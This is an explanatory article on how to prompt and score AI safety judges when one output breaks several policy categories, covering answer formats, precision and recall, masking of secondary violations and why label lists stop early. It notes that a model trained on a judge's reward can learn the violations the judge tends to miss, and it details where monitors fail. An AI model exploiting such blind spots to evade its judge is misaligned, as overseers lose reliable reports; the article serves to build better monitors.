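# One overall verdict or a checklist of categories: prompting AI judges when an output breaks several rules

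## What an AI judge can be asked about an output that breaks several rules

An AI judge is a language model that assesses another model's output against a policy or a rubric. A policy lists what an output must not do, usually under categories such as privacy or harassment. A rubric lists criteria that a good output meets. The judge answers in the form its prompt specifies, which may be one word, a number, a list of categories, or a yes or no for every rule.

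The form of the answer matters most when an output breaks several rules at once. A judge that may answer only "safe" or "unsafe" can't report that there was more than one violation. Requiring an answer for every category lets the judge report them all, but it also creates more chances for the judge to be wrong and to contradict itself, and it may cost more to run. A developer therefore wants to know how much information an overall verdict leaves out, and how much error and expense a checklist would add.

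How much detail a developer needs depends on the job. Blocking is the simplest job and requires little detail, since one serious violation is reason enough to stop an output. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal judge, Safety Reasoner, that checks the outputs of the company's image generator and its video model Sora 2 and blocks unsafe ones in real time. In some launches, this kind of reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. Although blocking requires little detail, Safety Reasoner also sorts outputs under a detailed taxonomy, because the right response depends on the category.

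Benchmarks use judges to count violations. In AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, evaluator models decide which of a system's responses violate the benchmark's standard. The system then gets an overall grade from Poor to Excellent, and another for each hazard, based on the percentage of responses that violate the standard. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the benchmark family covers 12 hazard categories, 59,624 test prompts and 109 models. Counting violations by category requires more from a judge than deciding whether to block an output. If the judge overlooks a privacy breach because the same response contains something worse, the count of privacy violations will be too low.

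In training, the judge's answers become the reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tries two ways of computing it. In the first, the judge assesses each criterion separately and a formula combines the answers by weight. In the second, the judge reads the whole rubric with its weights and returns one score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls criterion-by-criterion scoring the standard choice. A violation that the judge misses doesn't lower the reward, so the model can learn to commit the kinds of violations that the judge tends to miss.

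Finally, auditors use judges to search long transcripts for bad behaviour. Anthropic launched the open-source tool Petri in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The nonprofit Meridian Labs has since taken over its development. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor model holds a conversation with the model under test, by default for up to 30 turns. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy, and cites specific messages to justify each score.

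### A policy in categories and a reply that breaks three of them

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to write a policy for a judge, in this case an open-weight model that applies whatever policy the developer puts in the prompt. OpenAI recommends four parts: an instruction that sets the task and answer format, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating from acceptable content, and four to six short examples close to the boundary.

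Other judges come with a built-in policy. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists fourteen categories for the Llama Guard judges, from Violent Crimes to Code Interpreter Abuse, each defined in one or more sentences. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) has twenty-three categories. Developers can replace the categories in both.

Suppose a clinic offers its patients a health chatbot, and a user with a toothache asks it how much paracetamol he can take. The reply recommends twice the maximum daily dose, reveals another patient's name and hepatitis diagnosis, and calls the user an idiot for asking. Most people would count three violations, and there are also three under NVIDIA's categories: Unauthorized Advice, PII/Privacy (personally identifiable information) and Harassment. Under Meta's categories there are probably two, Specialized Advice for the dose and Privacy for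 the diagnosis. Meta's Hate category covers hatred based on protected characteristics, so a plain insult doesn't obviously fit there, and it doesn't obviously fit any other category on the list either.

Meta's Specialized Advice category also covers any specialized medical advice, so even a correct dose would violate it. A clinic that wants its assistant to discuss doses has to write its own definition. How a category is defined can change the verdict. In Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers, the comment "It is a great time to invest in gold!" passes when the prompt gives only category names, but is judged a violation when the prompt defines Specialized Advice to include guidance on investments.

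So suppose that the clinic writes a policy with four categories:

- Dangerous medical advice: a dose, a treatment or a delay likely to injure the user.
- Privacy: sensitive information about an identifiable person other than the user.
- Harassment: insults or threats against the user or anyone else.
- Self-harm: encouragement of suicide or self-injury, or instructions for it.

The toothache reply violates the first three. The dose is the most dangerous violation, so the disclosure and the insult are secondary violations, meaning any violations in an output other than the most severe or most obvious one.

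### Four ways to ask

A developer can put this policy to a judge in four ways. The simplest is a single verdict. The prompt contains the policy and the reply, and ends:

> Does the reply violate the policy? Answer with one word: safe or unsafe.

The judge returns "unsafe", which is correct, but it would return the same word for a reply with only the insult. With four categories, a reply can contain fifteen different combinations of violations, and all fifteen lead to "unsafe". With NVIDIA's twenty-three categories, more than eight million combinations do. A score has much the same limit. If the prompt asks for a harm rating from 1 to 10 and the judge returns 9, nobody can tell from the 9 whether the judge noticed the disclosure. OpenAI recommends a bare 0 or 1 when speed matters more than the reason for the decision.

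With some prompts, the judge returns a verdict and one category. OpenAI's guide includes such a format, with a single field for the violated category or rule, and tells developers to define which violation is dominant when there are several. For the toothache reply, the judge would enter "dangerous medical advice" in that field. It would have nowhere to record the privacy breach and the insult, even if it noticed both. A longer format in the same guide adds a list of rule identifiers and a short rationale.

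A label list removes that limit:

> On the first line write safe or unsafe. If unsafe, list the violated categories on the second line.

The ideal answer is "unsafe", followed by "dangerous medical advice, privacy, harassment". Vendors commonly use this format. Meta's judges return a line such as "S1,S2" under the verdict, and NVIDIA's model returns the category names in a structured record. Amazon Web Services suggests a yes or no plus a list of category codes, with C0 for no violation. Anthropic's sample prompt asks for a true-or-false field and a list of categories.

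The weakness of the label list is that an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one. If the judge writes "unsafe" and then only "dangerous medical advice", a program will accept the answer as well formed, but a reader can't tell whether the judge considered privacy and found no breach or stopped once it had found something serious. Prompts differ in how strongly they discourage incomplete lists. In Anthropic's guide, only the prompt for moderating many messages in one call instructs the model to select any number of violations that apply.

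A batched checklist makes the judge commit itself on every category, still in one call:

> For each category, answer yes if the reply violates it and no if it does not: dangerous medical advice, privacy, harassment, self-harm.

The correct answer is yes, yes, yes, no. A checklist can express the same sixteen sets as a label list, so in principle it carries no extra information. But the judge can no longer skip a category silently. If it misses the disclosure, it has to write "no" next to privacy, and a program can reject an answer with a blank. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to score chat models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. The judge reads the conversation, the response and the full list of criteria (an average of 12.9 per conversation, before poor ones are filtered out), then gives a yes or no for each criterion. Batching the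 criteria this way means the judge reads the conversation once instead of once per criterion. Anthropic's guide uses "batch processing" differently, to mean putting many messages in one prompt.

With separate checks, each category gets a call of its own:

> Policy: a reply must not contain sensitive information about an identifiable person other than the user. Does this reply violate the policy? Answer yes or no.

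Three more calls ask about medical advice, harassment and self-harm, and the correct answers to the four calls are again three yeses and one no. The privacy call still contains the whole reply, including the dangerous dose, but no definition of dangerous medical advice or earlier answer about it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) use separate calls as their primary way of running a language model as a judge. They cite the halo effect, in which a rater's impression on one criterion tends to pull the ratings on the others towards it. Psychologists have documented this effect in human raters since 1920.

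Neither checklist design produces a decision by itself. Someone still has to choose a rule for combining the answers, such as "unsafe if any answer is yes". Under that rule, each added question creates another chance of a false alarm.

### The two meanings of "holistic"

Papers on AI judges often contrast a "holistic" judge with one that works criterion by criterion, but they don't all mean the same thing by "holistic". For Malaquias Junior and colleagues, holistic scoring means a single verdict, given as a score from 1 to 10 for the whole response, even when the judge has a checklist as guidance. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses the word the same way for its single reward score, and so does *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), where a holistic judge compresses all the criteria into one verdict.

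Rao and Callison-Burch call a judge "holistic" when it reads the whole rubric at once and still returns one verdict for each criterion, which is a batched checklist.

The two usages are easy to confuse, and the mistake is serious. Suppose a paper reports that holistic judging does about as well as judging each criterion alone. In Rao and Callison-Burch's sense, that would mean a developer can put the questions about every criterion into one call, but it would not justify dropping those questions.

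### How to score the answers

Suppose the clinic tests a label-list judge on ten replies, and human reviewers have decided which violations each reply contains. The toothache reply is number 1.

| Reply | Violations present | Categories the judge names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | medical, privacy, harassment | medical |
| 2 | medical | medical, privacy |
| 3 | medical, harassment | medical |
| 4 | privacy | privacy |
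| 5 | self-harm | self-harm |
| 6 to 10 | none | none |

Recall for a category is the share of its real violations that the judge finds. Replies 1 and 4 breach privacy and the judge catches only reply 4, so recall for privacy is 1/2. The false-positive rate is the share of replies without the violation that the judge flags. The other eight replies don't breach privacy, but the judge flags reply 2, so the false-positive rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are right. The judge flags privacy twice and is right once, so precision is also 1/2.

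F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With TP for correct flags, FP for false ones and FN for missed violations, it comes to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

For privacy, that is 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. Medical advice and self-harm each score 1. Harassment scores 0 because the judge missed both cases and never named the category.

There are two usual ways to combine four F1 scores into one. Macro-averaged F1 is their plain mean, (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.625. Micro-averaged F1 is calculated from the counts pooled across all categories. Here the judge has 5 correct flags, 1 false flag and 3 misses, which gives 10/14, or about 0.71. The macro average weights all categories equally, while the micro average weights them roughly by how often they occur, so a judge that does very badly on one rare category can still have a good micro score.

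Exact-match accuracy is the strictest of these measures. A reply counts as correct only if the judge's whole set of labels is right, so finding two of three violations scores the same as finding none. The judge fails on replies 1, 2 and 3 and scores 7 out of 10, but five of those seven are easy replies with no violations.

Plain accuracy over all forty yes/no decisions (ten replies, four categories) would be much higher, at 36 out of 40. But a judge that never flagged anything would get 32, because the correct answer is "no" for 32 of the decisions.

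AI judges can score much lower on exact match than on F1. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) put several policies into one prompt and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under all of them. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, Safety Reasoner 52.2%, and the smallest general-purpose model 32.1%. On two public moderation datasets, the same group of models had F1 scores between about 76% and 83%. The datasets and policies differ, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole gap, but a judge with an exact-match score of 46% could still get most individual labels right.

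The clinic's judge makes no mistakes if it is scored only on safe versus unsafe. It calls all five bad replies unsafe and all five good ones safe, so recall is 100%, the false-positive rate is zero and F1 is 1. But it found only one of the three violations in the toothache reply, and it missed all three secondary violations in the test. Its four labelling errors don't change any safe/unsafe answer, because each is on a reply that the judge correctly flagged for something else.

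The table doesn't show why the judge missed them. The judge caught the privacy breach that stood alone in reply 4 but missed the one that appeared beside a dangerous dose. This looks like masking, where the presence of one violation makes a judge less likely to detect another in the same output, but the evidence is only one reply of each kind. Harassment never occurs alone in these ten replies, so the table can't rule out that the judge is simply bad at recognising insults. To tell these explanations apart, the clinic would have to test the judge on the same violation both alone and alongside another.

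## How a single verdict loses secondary violations

A secondary violation can go missing in two ways. The judge may detect it but have nowhere to record it, because the prompt allows only one word or one number. It may also miss the violation because the same output contains a more obvious one. The first loss is certain, and a developer can see it by reading the prompt, because "unsafe" doesn't identify which rules a reply broke, however good the judge is. The second is called masking, and only experiments can show whether it happens.

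A longer answer format lets the judge record every violation it found. It helps with overlooked violations only if a question about privacy, for example, also makes the judge check more carefully for privacy breaches.

### When one verdict is enough

Blocking doesn't need the detail, since the clinic would stop the toothache reply whether or not the judge also noticed the hepatitis diagnosis.

Measuring how often each rule is broken requires a record of secondary violations. Suppose a developer has 1,000 unsafe outputs, of which 300 breach privacy, and 180 of those 300 also contain a worse violation. The judge makes no mistakes, but its prompt has a single field for the worst violation. It enters "privacy" only for the 120 outputs where privacy is the worst problem, so the developer's report shows 120 privacy breaches instead of 300.

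Now suppose the developer retrains the model and eliminates all the worse violations, without changing how it handles personal information. The same judge records 300 privacy breaches, a 150% rise, although the model breaches privacy exactly as often as before. Conversely, if a new version of the model added a dangerous dose to every reply that breached privacy, the privacy count would fall to zero even though the breaches remained.

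Counting each policy separately avoids this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels sampled content using an expert-reviewed policy description. Before a policy's metric goes live, the model's results must be close enough to the majority vote of three human labels.

A single verdict also makes a reply harder to repair. If the clinic sends the toothache reply back to the chatbot with the note "dangerous medical advice", the chatbot may correct the dose but leave the insult and somebody else's diagnosis in place. Removing them would then take two more rounds of judging and rewriting. A system that rewrites once and doesn't check again would send both to the patient.

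Several parts of a prompt can each limit the judge to one violation. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark where models look for gaps in research plans, uses a standard prompt under which the model must rank the candidate defects and report only the strongest. For a test that allowed several defects, the researchers changed the task statement, the ranking instruction, a rule against naming more than one defect, and the output format. If they had changed only the output format, the other instructions would still have limited the model to one defect.

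When the verdict serves as a training reward, a reply that fixes some violations but not all of them gets no credit. Suppose a safe reply scores 1 and an unsafe one scores 0. The toothache reply scores 0, and so does a version with the correct dose and no diagnosis that still contains the insult. If every reply the model tries contains at least one violation, all the rewards are equal and training can't favor the better replies. Subtracting a point for each violated category would give replies with fewer violations higher rewards.

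Scoring several categories doesn't help if none of them covers the problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored a company's live transaction agent. The judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that humans confirmed. Its rubric had just three categories (intent, brand voice and personalization), and the paper gives this as the reason for the misses. The rubric can't be the only reason, since detection also got steadily worse as problems spread across more turns of the conversation.

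### Masking and the four-cell test

The idea that one finding can hide another comes from radiology. Radiologists have known since the 1960s that a reader who finds one abnormality in an image becomes more likely to miss a second, an effect called satisfaction of search. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews three explanations: the reader stops looking too soon, starts looking for things that resemble the first find, or has less attention and memory left for the rest of the image. Each has some support, but none explains all the results.

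In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked 60 lay people and a smaller group of radiologists to find faint faces in photographs of forests. Both groups missed the harder faces more often when the photograph also contained an easier one, and the effect was largest in people who stopped searching soonest after finding their first face. These results are a reason to test AI judges but not evidence about them, because a language model has no gaze to move around an image. The study's methods would work well for such tests.

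For a violation B and a more obvious violation A, masking is a difference between two recalls:

masking = (recall of B when B is alone) − (recall of B when A is also present)

The test needs outputs of four kinds. Suppose there are 200 of each:

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | neither | B only: judge finds B in 170 |
| A present | A only | both: judge finds B in 130 |

Recall of B is 170/200 = 0.85 when B is the only violation and 130/200 = 0.65 when A is also present, so masking is 0.20. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.28, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A test of this size couldn't reliably detect masking of 0.05.

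This works only if the judge names categories. With a single verdict, it would label every output in the bottom row "unsafe", and nobody could tell whether it had detected B.

Masking also distorts counts, even when the judge can record every category. Suppose the judge has these two recalls on the 300 privacy breaches from before. It would find 85% of the 120 breaches that have nothing worse beside them and 65% of the other 180, for a total of 102 + 117 = 219. Once the worse violations were gone, it would find 85% of all 300, or 255. The rise from 219 to 255 is much smaller than a jump from 120 to 300, but the developer would still see privacy getting worse when it hadn't changed.

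The two cells without B show why recall fell. Suppose the judge wrongly flags B in 10 of the 200 "neither" outputs. If it also wrongly flags B in 10 of the 200 "A only" outputs, then A has made it worse at telling whether B is present. If it does so in only 2 of them, then A has made it less likely to flag B, whether or not B is present.

The signal detection measure d′ separates these cases. It equals z(recall) − z(false-positive rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For B alone, d′ is about 2.7. With A present, it drops to about 2.0 in the case with 10 false alarms but stays at about 2.7 in the case with 2 false alarms. In the second case, the judge can distinguish B as well as it does when B occurs alone, and telling it to flag B on weaker evidence might recover the missing violations. Adamo and colleagues describe both patterns in radiologists.

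The "A only" cell can also reveal the opposite problem. If the judge falsely flags B more often when A is present, A may be biasing its assessment of the rest of the reply, as the halo effect would predict.

The outputs in the four cells should be as alike as possible apart from the violations. The clinic could start with a reply that contains both a dangerous dose and a leaked diagnosis. Correcting only the dose gives "B only", removing only the diagnosis gives "A only", and doing both gives "neither". Hollingworth and colleagues built their photographs this way, starting with both faces and deleting one or the other.

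Without that matching, several other things can look like masking. Secondary violations are often subtler than the main one, and subtle errors are harder to find whether or not other errors are present. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), where researchers planted errors in scientific papers, almost every system detected errors more often as their severity increased. Detection also varied widely by type of error. On astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 80% of planted numerical errors but only 22% of planted citation errors. If secondary violations also tend to be of the harder types, a judge will miss more of them even without masking.

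*Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) found that models were less likely to detect a security flaw when the file was longer or the flaw was near the end. Adding violation A usually makes an output longer and may push violation B further down, so the "B only" version needs harmless text of the same length where A would be.

Some psychologists compared targets that people found alone with targets that remained after they had found an easier one. Adamo and colleagues explain that this comparison exaggerated the effect because the targets left until second were disproportionately difficult. An evaluator who looked only at outputs where the judge named A first would risk the same mistake.

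### Tests with several errors in one output

There appears to be no published study that runs this test on safety violations. The closest experiment is about software. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, took code files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens from GitHub and had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rewrite them to contain one, three, five or nine security flaws. Five models then received each file with definitions of 25 flaw types and an instruction to identify all the flaws present. The answer was a label list. These are the recalls of Llama-3.3-70B, which the researchers rate the best performer overall:

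| Flaws per file | C | C++ | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 82% | 93% | 51% |
| 3 | 62% | 44% | 61% | 40% |
| 5 | 54% | 37% | 50% | 51% |
| 9 | 46% | 45% | 43% | 59% |

In C and JavaScript the fall is steep and continuous, and all five models show it. GPT-4o mini dropped from 95% to 27% in JavaScript. In C++ most of the damage is done by the third flaw. Python is strange: recall falls between one flaw and three, then climbs again, and for Llama it ends up higher than it started. (The published Python figures for one of the other models, Mistral, are identical to its C figures, which looks like a copying error.)

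Pushkar and colleagues describe the models as "giving up" after a few issues, which is roughly right, but the models don't all stop at the same point. Multiplying recall by the number of flaws shows that Llama found an average of 1.9 flaws in C files with three, 2.7 in files with five and 4.2 in files with nine. Qwen2.5-32B came much closer to stopping after the first flaw, with averages of 0.7, 1.1 and 1.3 for the same flaw counts.

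The table doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because the experiment has no matched cells. A file with nine flaws contains different flaws from a file with one, and they may be less natural, since the rewriting model had to find nine that could fit. The paper also describes no check that the flaws were actually inserted. Inserting nine subtle flaws in one rewrite is harder than inserting one, so some of the flaws the judge missed may never have been there. Another reason for caution is that precision is at or near 100% in almost every row, which is odd for ordinary GitHub code that could easily have had flaws of its own. The models are also several generations old. The results make masking more plausible, but they don't show how large it is in a current AI judge reading a chatbot's reply.

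Translation research has data suited to a better test of masking. In a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), annotators mark each stretch of text that contains an error and give it a type and a severity. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares such annotations from four language models with those of professionals. *HiMATE* (2025) observes that language models struggle to locate the errors accurately, and reports that its own method, which uses several cooperating model agents, roughly doubles the recall of the best earlier method it tested. Both papers compare methods or models, so to look for masking, a researcher would have to group the translated segments by how many errors they contain and calculate recall for each group.

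Averaging recall by segment can also hide missed errors. Suppose a judge finds the only error in one segment and one of five errors in another. Averaging the two recalls gives (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, but the judge has found two of the six errors, a recall of 0.33. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) pools errors across segments for this reason, and warns that averaging by segment can make evaluators with low recall look better than they are.

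The closest match in content moderation is the benchmark *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026). It has 1,400 texts and twelve categories, and 81% of its 980 unsafe texts violate more than one category. The judge lists the categories that each text violates. The most relevant measure here is coverage, the share of a text's true categories that the judge names, averaged over the unsafe texts. DeepSeek-v3.1 reached 0.86, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.81, and Kimi K2 reached 0.64.

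A judge that named exactly one correct label for each unsafe text would have a coverage of about 0.57, based on the number of labels on each text. DeepSeek-v3.1's coverage is higher, so it must be finding many secondary violations. With its reasoning mode on, though, its coverage fell to 0.63, not far above that baseline.

Dong and colleagues conclude that models flag the dominant violation and overlook others alongside it. Their main evidence is the gap between micro and macro F1, which were 0.79 and 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But that gap shows that the model does poorly on rare categories such as drug abuse and disability, and it might do just as badly when those violations appear alone. The paper doesn't report coverage by number of labels, though 187 of the unsafe texts have only one label and would make a natural comparison group.

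The reference labels are also open to dispute. One text stereotypes white Americans as people who breed fighting dogs to pay for drugs, and its reference labels are race-nationality and drug abuse. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all named only the first. The first violation may have masked the second, but the benchmark defines drug abuse as encouraging, glorifying or giving instructions for illegal drug use or trafficking, and the text arguably does none of those. Three language models (DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o) produced most of the labels, and humans settled the cases where all three disagreed. These models were also among those tested, which may have helped their scores.

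### Overlooked or left out

A missing label doesn't prove that the judge failed to detect the violation. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error, and the best system caught 27% of the errors. That system had identified some of the others in its working log but left them out of the final review. No paper had a second planted error that could have masked the first, so low recall alone is weak evidence that one violation masks another.

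The wording of the prompt can also change how many errors a model reports. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gives models passages with language errors and varies the number of errors that the prompt mentions. In one case, GPT-4o reported one error when the prompt gave no number and six when the prompt suggested six, mostly by adding trivial or imaginary ones. On another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from eleven errors to two when the prompt suggested two. These are individual cases, and not all of them follow this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported two errors when the prompt suggested five. Still, a judge that lists one violation may have interpreted the prompt as a request for about one.

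Models omit the most when told to concentrate on something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology scenarios that each contained a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models reported the life-threatening finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings. When asked instead for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported that finding in 8% of scenarios and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The nodule was present in both cases, so the difference came from the instruction. The study is a single-author preprint that relied mainly on language models to score the answers, but gaps this large are unlikely to be scoring errors.

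A developer can check which kind of omission occurred by asking the judge directly about B for the outputs in the "both" cell where it left B off its label list. If the judge now answers yes, it could detect the violation, but the original prompt didn't get it to report B. The developer also has to ask the same question about the "A only" outputs, because a judge that answers yes to those too is just agreeing with the question.

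## How moderation classifiers name several categories at once

A judge can report a secondary violation only if its output format allows more than one category, and moderation classifiers do this in different ways. Some compute a score for every category, while others write "unsafe" followed by a list of categories. Google's ShieldGemma answers a separate prompt for each type of harm and takes the highest score as the overall one. Classifiers that write a list can leave out violations, because they generate one label at a time and can stop before naming every category that applies.

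### A score for every category

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of OpenAI's moderation service. The researchers gave a language model a separate output layer for each of eight categories to keep the categories from interfering with one another.

OpenAI's *Moderation* documents the current service, which returns an overall flag and, for each of thirteen categories, a yes or no and a score from 0 to 1. In one example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence, and close to zero for everything else. The first two scores can add up to more than 1 because the categories don't share a fixed total, so a high score for one doesn't force down the others.

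The thirteen categories don't include privacy or medical advice. For the toothache reply, the service could flag the insult, the least serious of the three violations, but would have no field for the dangerous dose or the hepatitis diagnosis.

Some scores are also more reliable than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category's AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise the flags remain as the threshold drops to catch more violations. A perfect classifier scores 1. The AUPRC is 0.950 for sexual content and 0.832 for harassment, but only 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Every subcategory scores lower than its parent category. Part of that gap may arise because violations in the subcategories are rarer, which lowers AUPRC even if the classifier ranks texts equally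 well. The tests, which date from 2024, measure one category at a time, so they can't reveal masking.

With separate scores, a developer can set a different threshold for each category. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, built small classifiers that score seven categories separately, with a default threshold of 0.5. The output is "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories above their thresholds, highest score first. Unlike a language model writing such a list, the classifier scores all seven categories before it outputs any codes. If privacy scores 0.4, the developer can include it in the output by lowering the privacy threshold, without retraining.

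These classifiers can still miss categories that were left out of their training labels. Llama Guard 3 labelled the roughly 97,000 prompts used to train the small classifier. If it left a secondary category off its list, the small classifier learned to give that category a low score. Llama Guard 3 had the best macro F1 of the candidate teacher models, but that was only 0.517.

### A list after "unsafe"

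Later moderation classifiers followed Meta's first Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model, in listing category labels. Its overall score is the probability of its first output word, "safe" or "unsafe" (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*).

Later judges kept the format, including Llama Guard 2, whose default prompt appears in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025). *ThinkGuard* (2025) asks for a verdict, then a list of categories, then a detailed explanation. If the model answers in that order, it finishes the list before it writes the explanation, so the explanation can't add categories to the list.

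To get per-category results for the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues put one category at a time in the prompt and used the resulting safe/unsafe score for that category. These results don't test the lists of violated categories that the model produces. A good privacy score, for example, doesn't show that the model would have included privacy in a list that began with a more serious violation.

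The model learned to apply only the categories in its prompt because the researchers varied those categories during training. They randomly removed categories that an example didn't violate, and in some examples they removed all the violated categories and changed the label to "safe".

### A prompt for each type of harm

ShieldGemma, which Google released in 2024, normally checks each type of harm separately. It scores each type by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", and the highest score becomes the overall score. Inan and colleagues also use the highest score for moderation services that return a score per category.

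Suppose the clinic runs its four categories this way and the toothache reply scores 0.95 for dangerous medical advice, 0.80 for privacy, 0.60 for harassment and 0.02 for self-harm. The overall score is the maximum, 0.95. Deleting the diagnosis and the insult would not change it, so the maximum alone hides secondary violations, as a single verdict does. But the judge has already produced the other three scores, and the clinic only has to save them.

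### Why a list can stop early

A model that writes a label has to choose it over the alternatives, and that choice loses information that separate scores keep. Both methods start from a raw score z for each category. A classifier with independent scores typically converts each one by itself with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z). A language model uses the softmax function, which divides e^z by the sum of that quantity over all the options, so the probabilities must add up to 1. Here is how the two methods would treat the same invented raw scores for the toothache reply, if the four categories were the only options:

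| Category | Raw score | Independent probability | Probability of being the next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | 4 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Privacy | 2 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Harassment | 1 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Self-harm | −4 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the independent probabilities flag all three violations. In the last column only medical advice is above 0.5.

The 0.11 for privacy is also ambiguous. If all four raw scores were 3.5 lower, the last column wouldn't change, but the independent probability for privacy would drop from 0.88 to 0.18. So a privacy breach can be either likely or unlikely when its next-label probability is 0.11.

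After the first label, the model either continues the list or ends the line. It can still output "privacy" as the second label, so an incomplete list is not inevitable.

*Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters list several labels at once. The tasks were to name the emotions in short online texts, the moral concerns in a text, or the objects in a box after a series of moves. Each prompt included ten worked examples.

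The larger and fine-tuned models usually gave one label nearly all the probability at each step and gave almost none to the others, including labels they wrote next. In the tweets, the second most probable label at the first step was not the second label written in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. In most of those cases, the model never wrote it at all. Accuracy also fell from the first label to the second.

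The label probabilities were poor predictors of when a list would end. In some of the models, the second most likely label had a higher probability when the list was about to stop than when it was about to continue, although a high probability should mean that another label is coming. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models perform a series of single-label classifications rather than weighing all the labels together.

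There is some evidence that these models detect more than they list. The researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the internal activations of the 70-billion-parameter model. On moral concerns, the probe reached an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the fine-tuned model's written lists. On emotions, the probe had no advantage, scoring 0.56 against 0.58 for the lists. A fine-tuned BERT, a far smaller model from 2018, beat the written lists on both tasks, scoring 0.82 on moral concerns and 0.64 on emotions.

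These tasks aren't safety moderation, and Llama 3 is now an old model. Accuracy may also drop on second labels simply because the second emotion in a tweet is often fainter than the first. The results help explain how secondary violations could be left off a list, but they don't measure how many a current judge misses.

One finding was that the share of answers with several labels roughly matched the share of such examples in the prompt. If a clinic's prompt has five examples of bad replies, each with a single violation, the judge may learn to name only one category. Replacing two of them with replies that break several rules would be easy to try, although too many such examples could teach the judge to add categories that don't apply.

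A reasoning model can also work around the problem by going through the whole policy before it writes its first label, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does. But reasoning doesn't guarantee a fuller list. In the GMP benchmark, DeepSeek-v3.1 named a smaller share of the true categories with its reasoning mode on than with it off.

### Training examples with only one category

A judge's training examples can also encourage it to list fewer categories. Meta's training and test data for the first Llama Guard contained 13,997 prompts and responses. The published counts for the six harm categories and "safe" add up to 13,997 for the prompts and again for the responses. So each item had one label, even though the output format allowed several.

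Under Meta's definitions, Criminal Planning applied only to content that fit no other category, so a text encouraging a violent crime was supposed to get Violence & Hate alone. Markov and colleagues also tried to make their categories as mutually exclusive as possible, to reduce ambiguity for the people labelling the data. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but a rule that assigns an overlapping case to just one category leaves no record of the other.

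*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1.5 million training instances for judges that assess images, requests and responses. It uses fifteen harm categories but assigns at most one to each instance. Although the output field is called "Categories", the model learns to fill it with a single category or "none".

No experiment here compares the same judge trained on one label per example and on complete sets of labels, so the size of the effect is unknown. But a model trained only on one-item lists has not been trained to write a second item. Before using a judge to count violations, a developer could check how many categories its training examples typically had.

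### Several policies in one prompt

In OpenAI's exact-match test, which put several policies into each prompt, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%. Training for policy classification helped, as the smaller safeguard model scored 43.6% and the general-purpose model of the same size scored 32.1%. The smaller safeguard model also slightly beat the much larger gpt-5-thinking, which scored 43.2%.

OpenAI doesn't state how many policies each prompt contained, and the scores mean little without that number. If errors on different policies were independent, a judge could reach 46% by being right 68% of the time on each of two policies, 86% on each of five, or 93% on each of ten. The scores also don't distinguish missed violations from false alarms.

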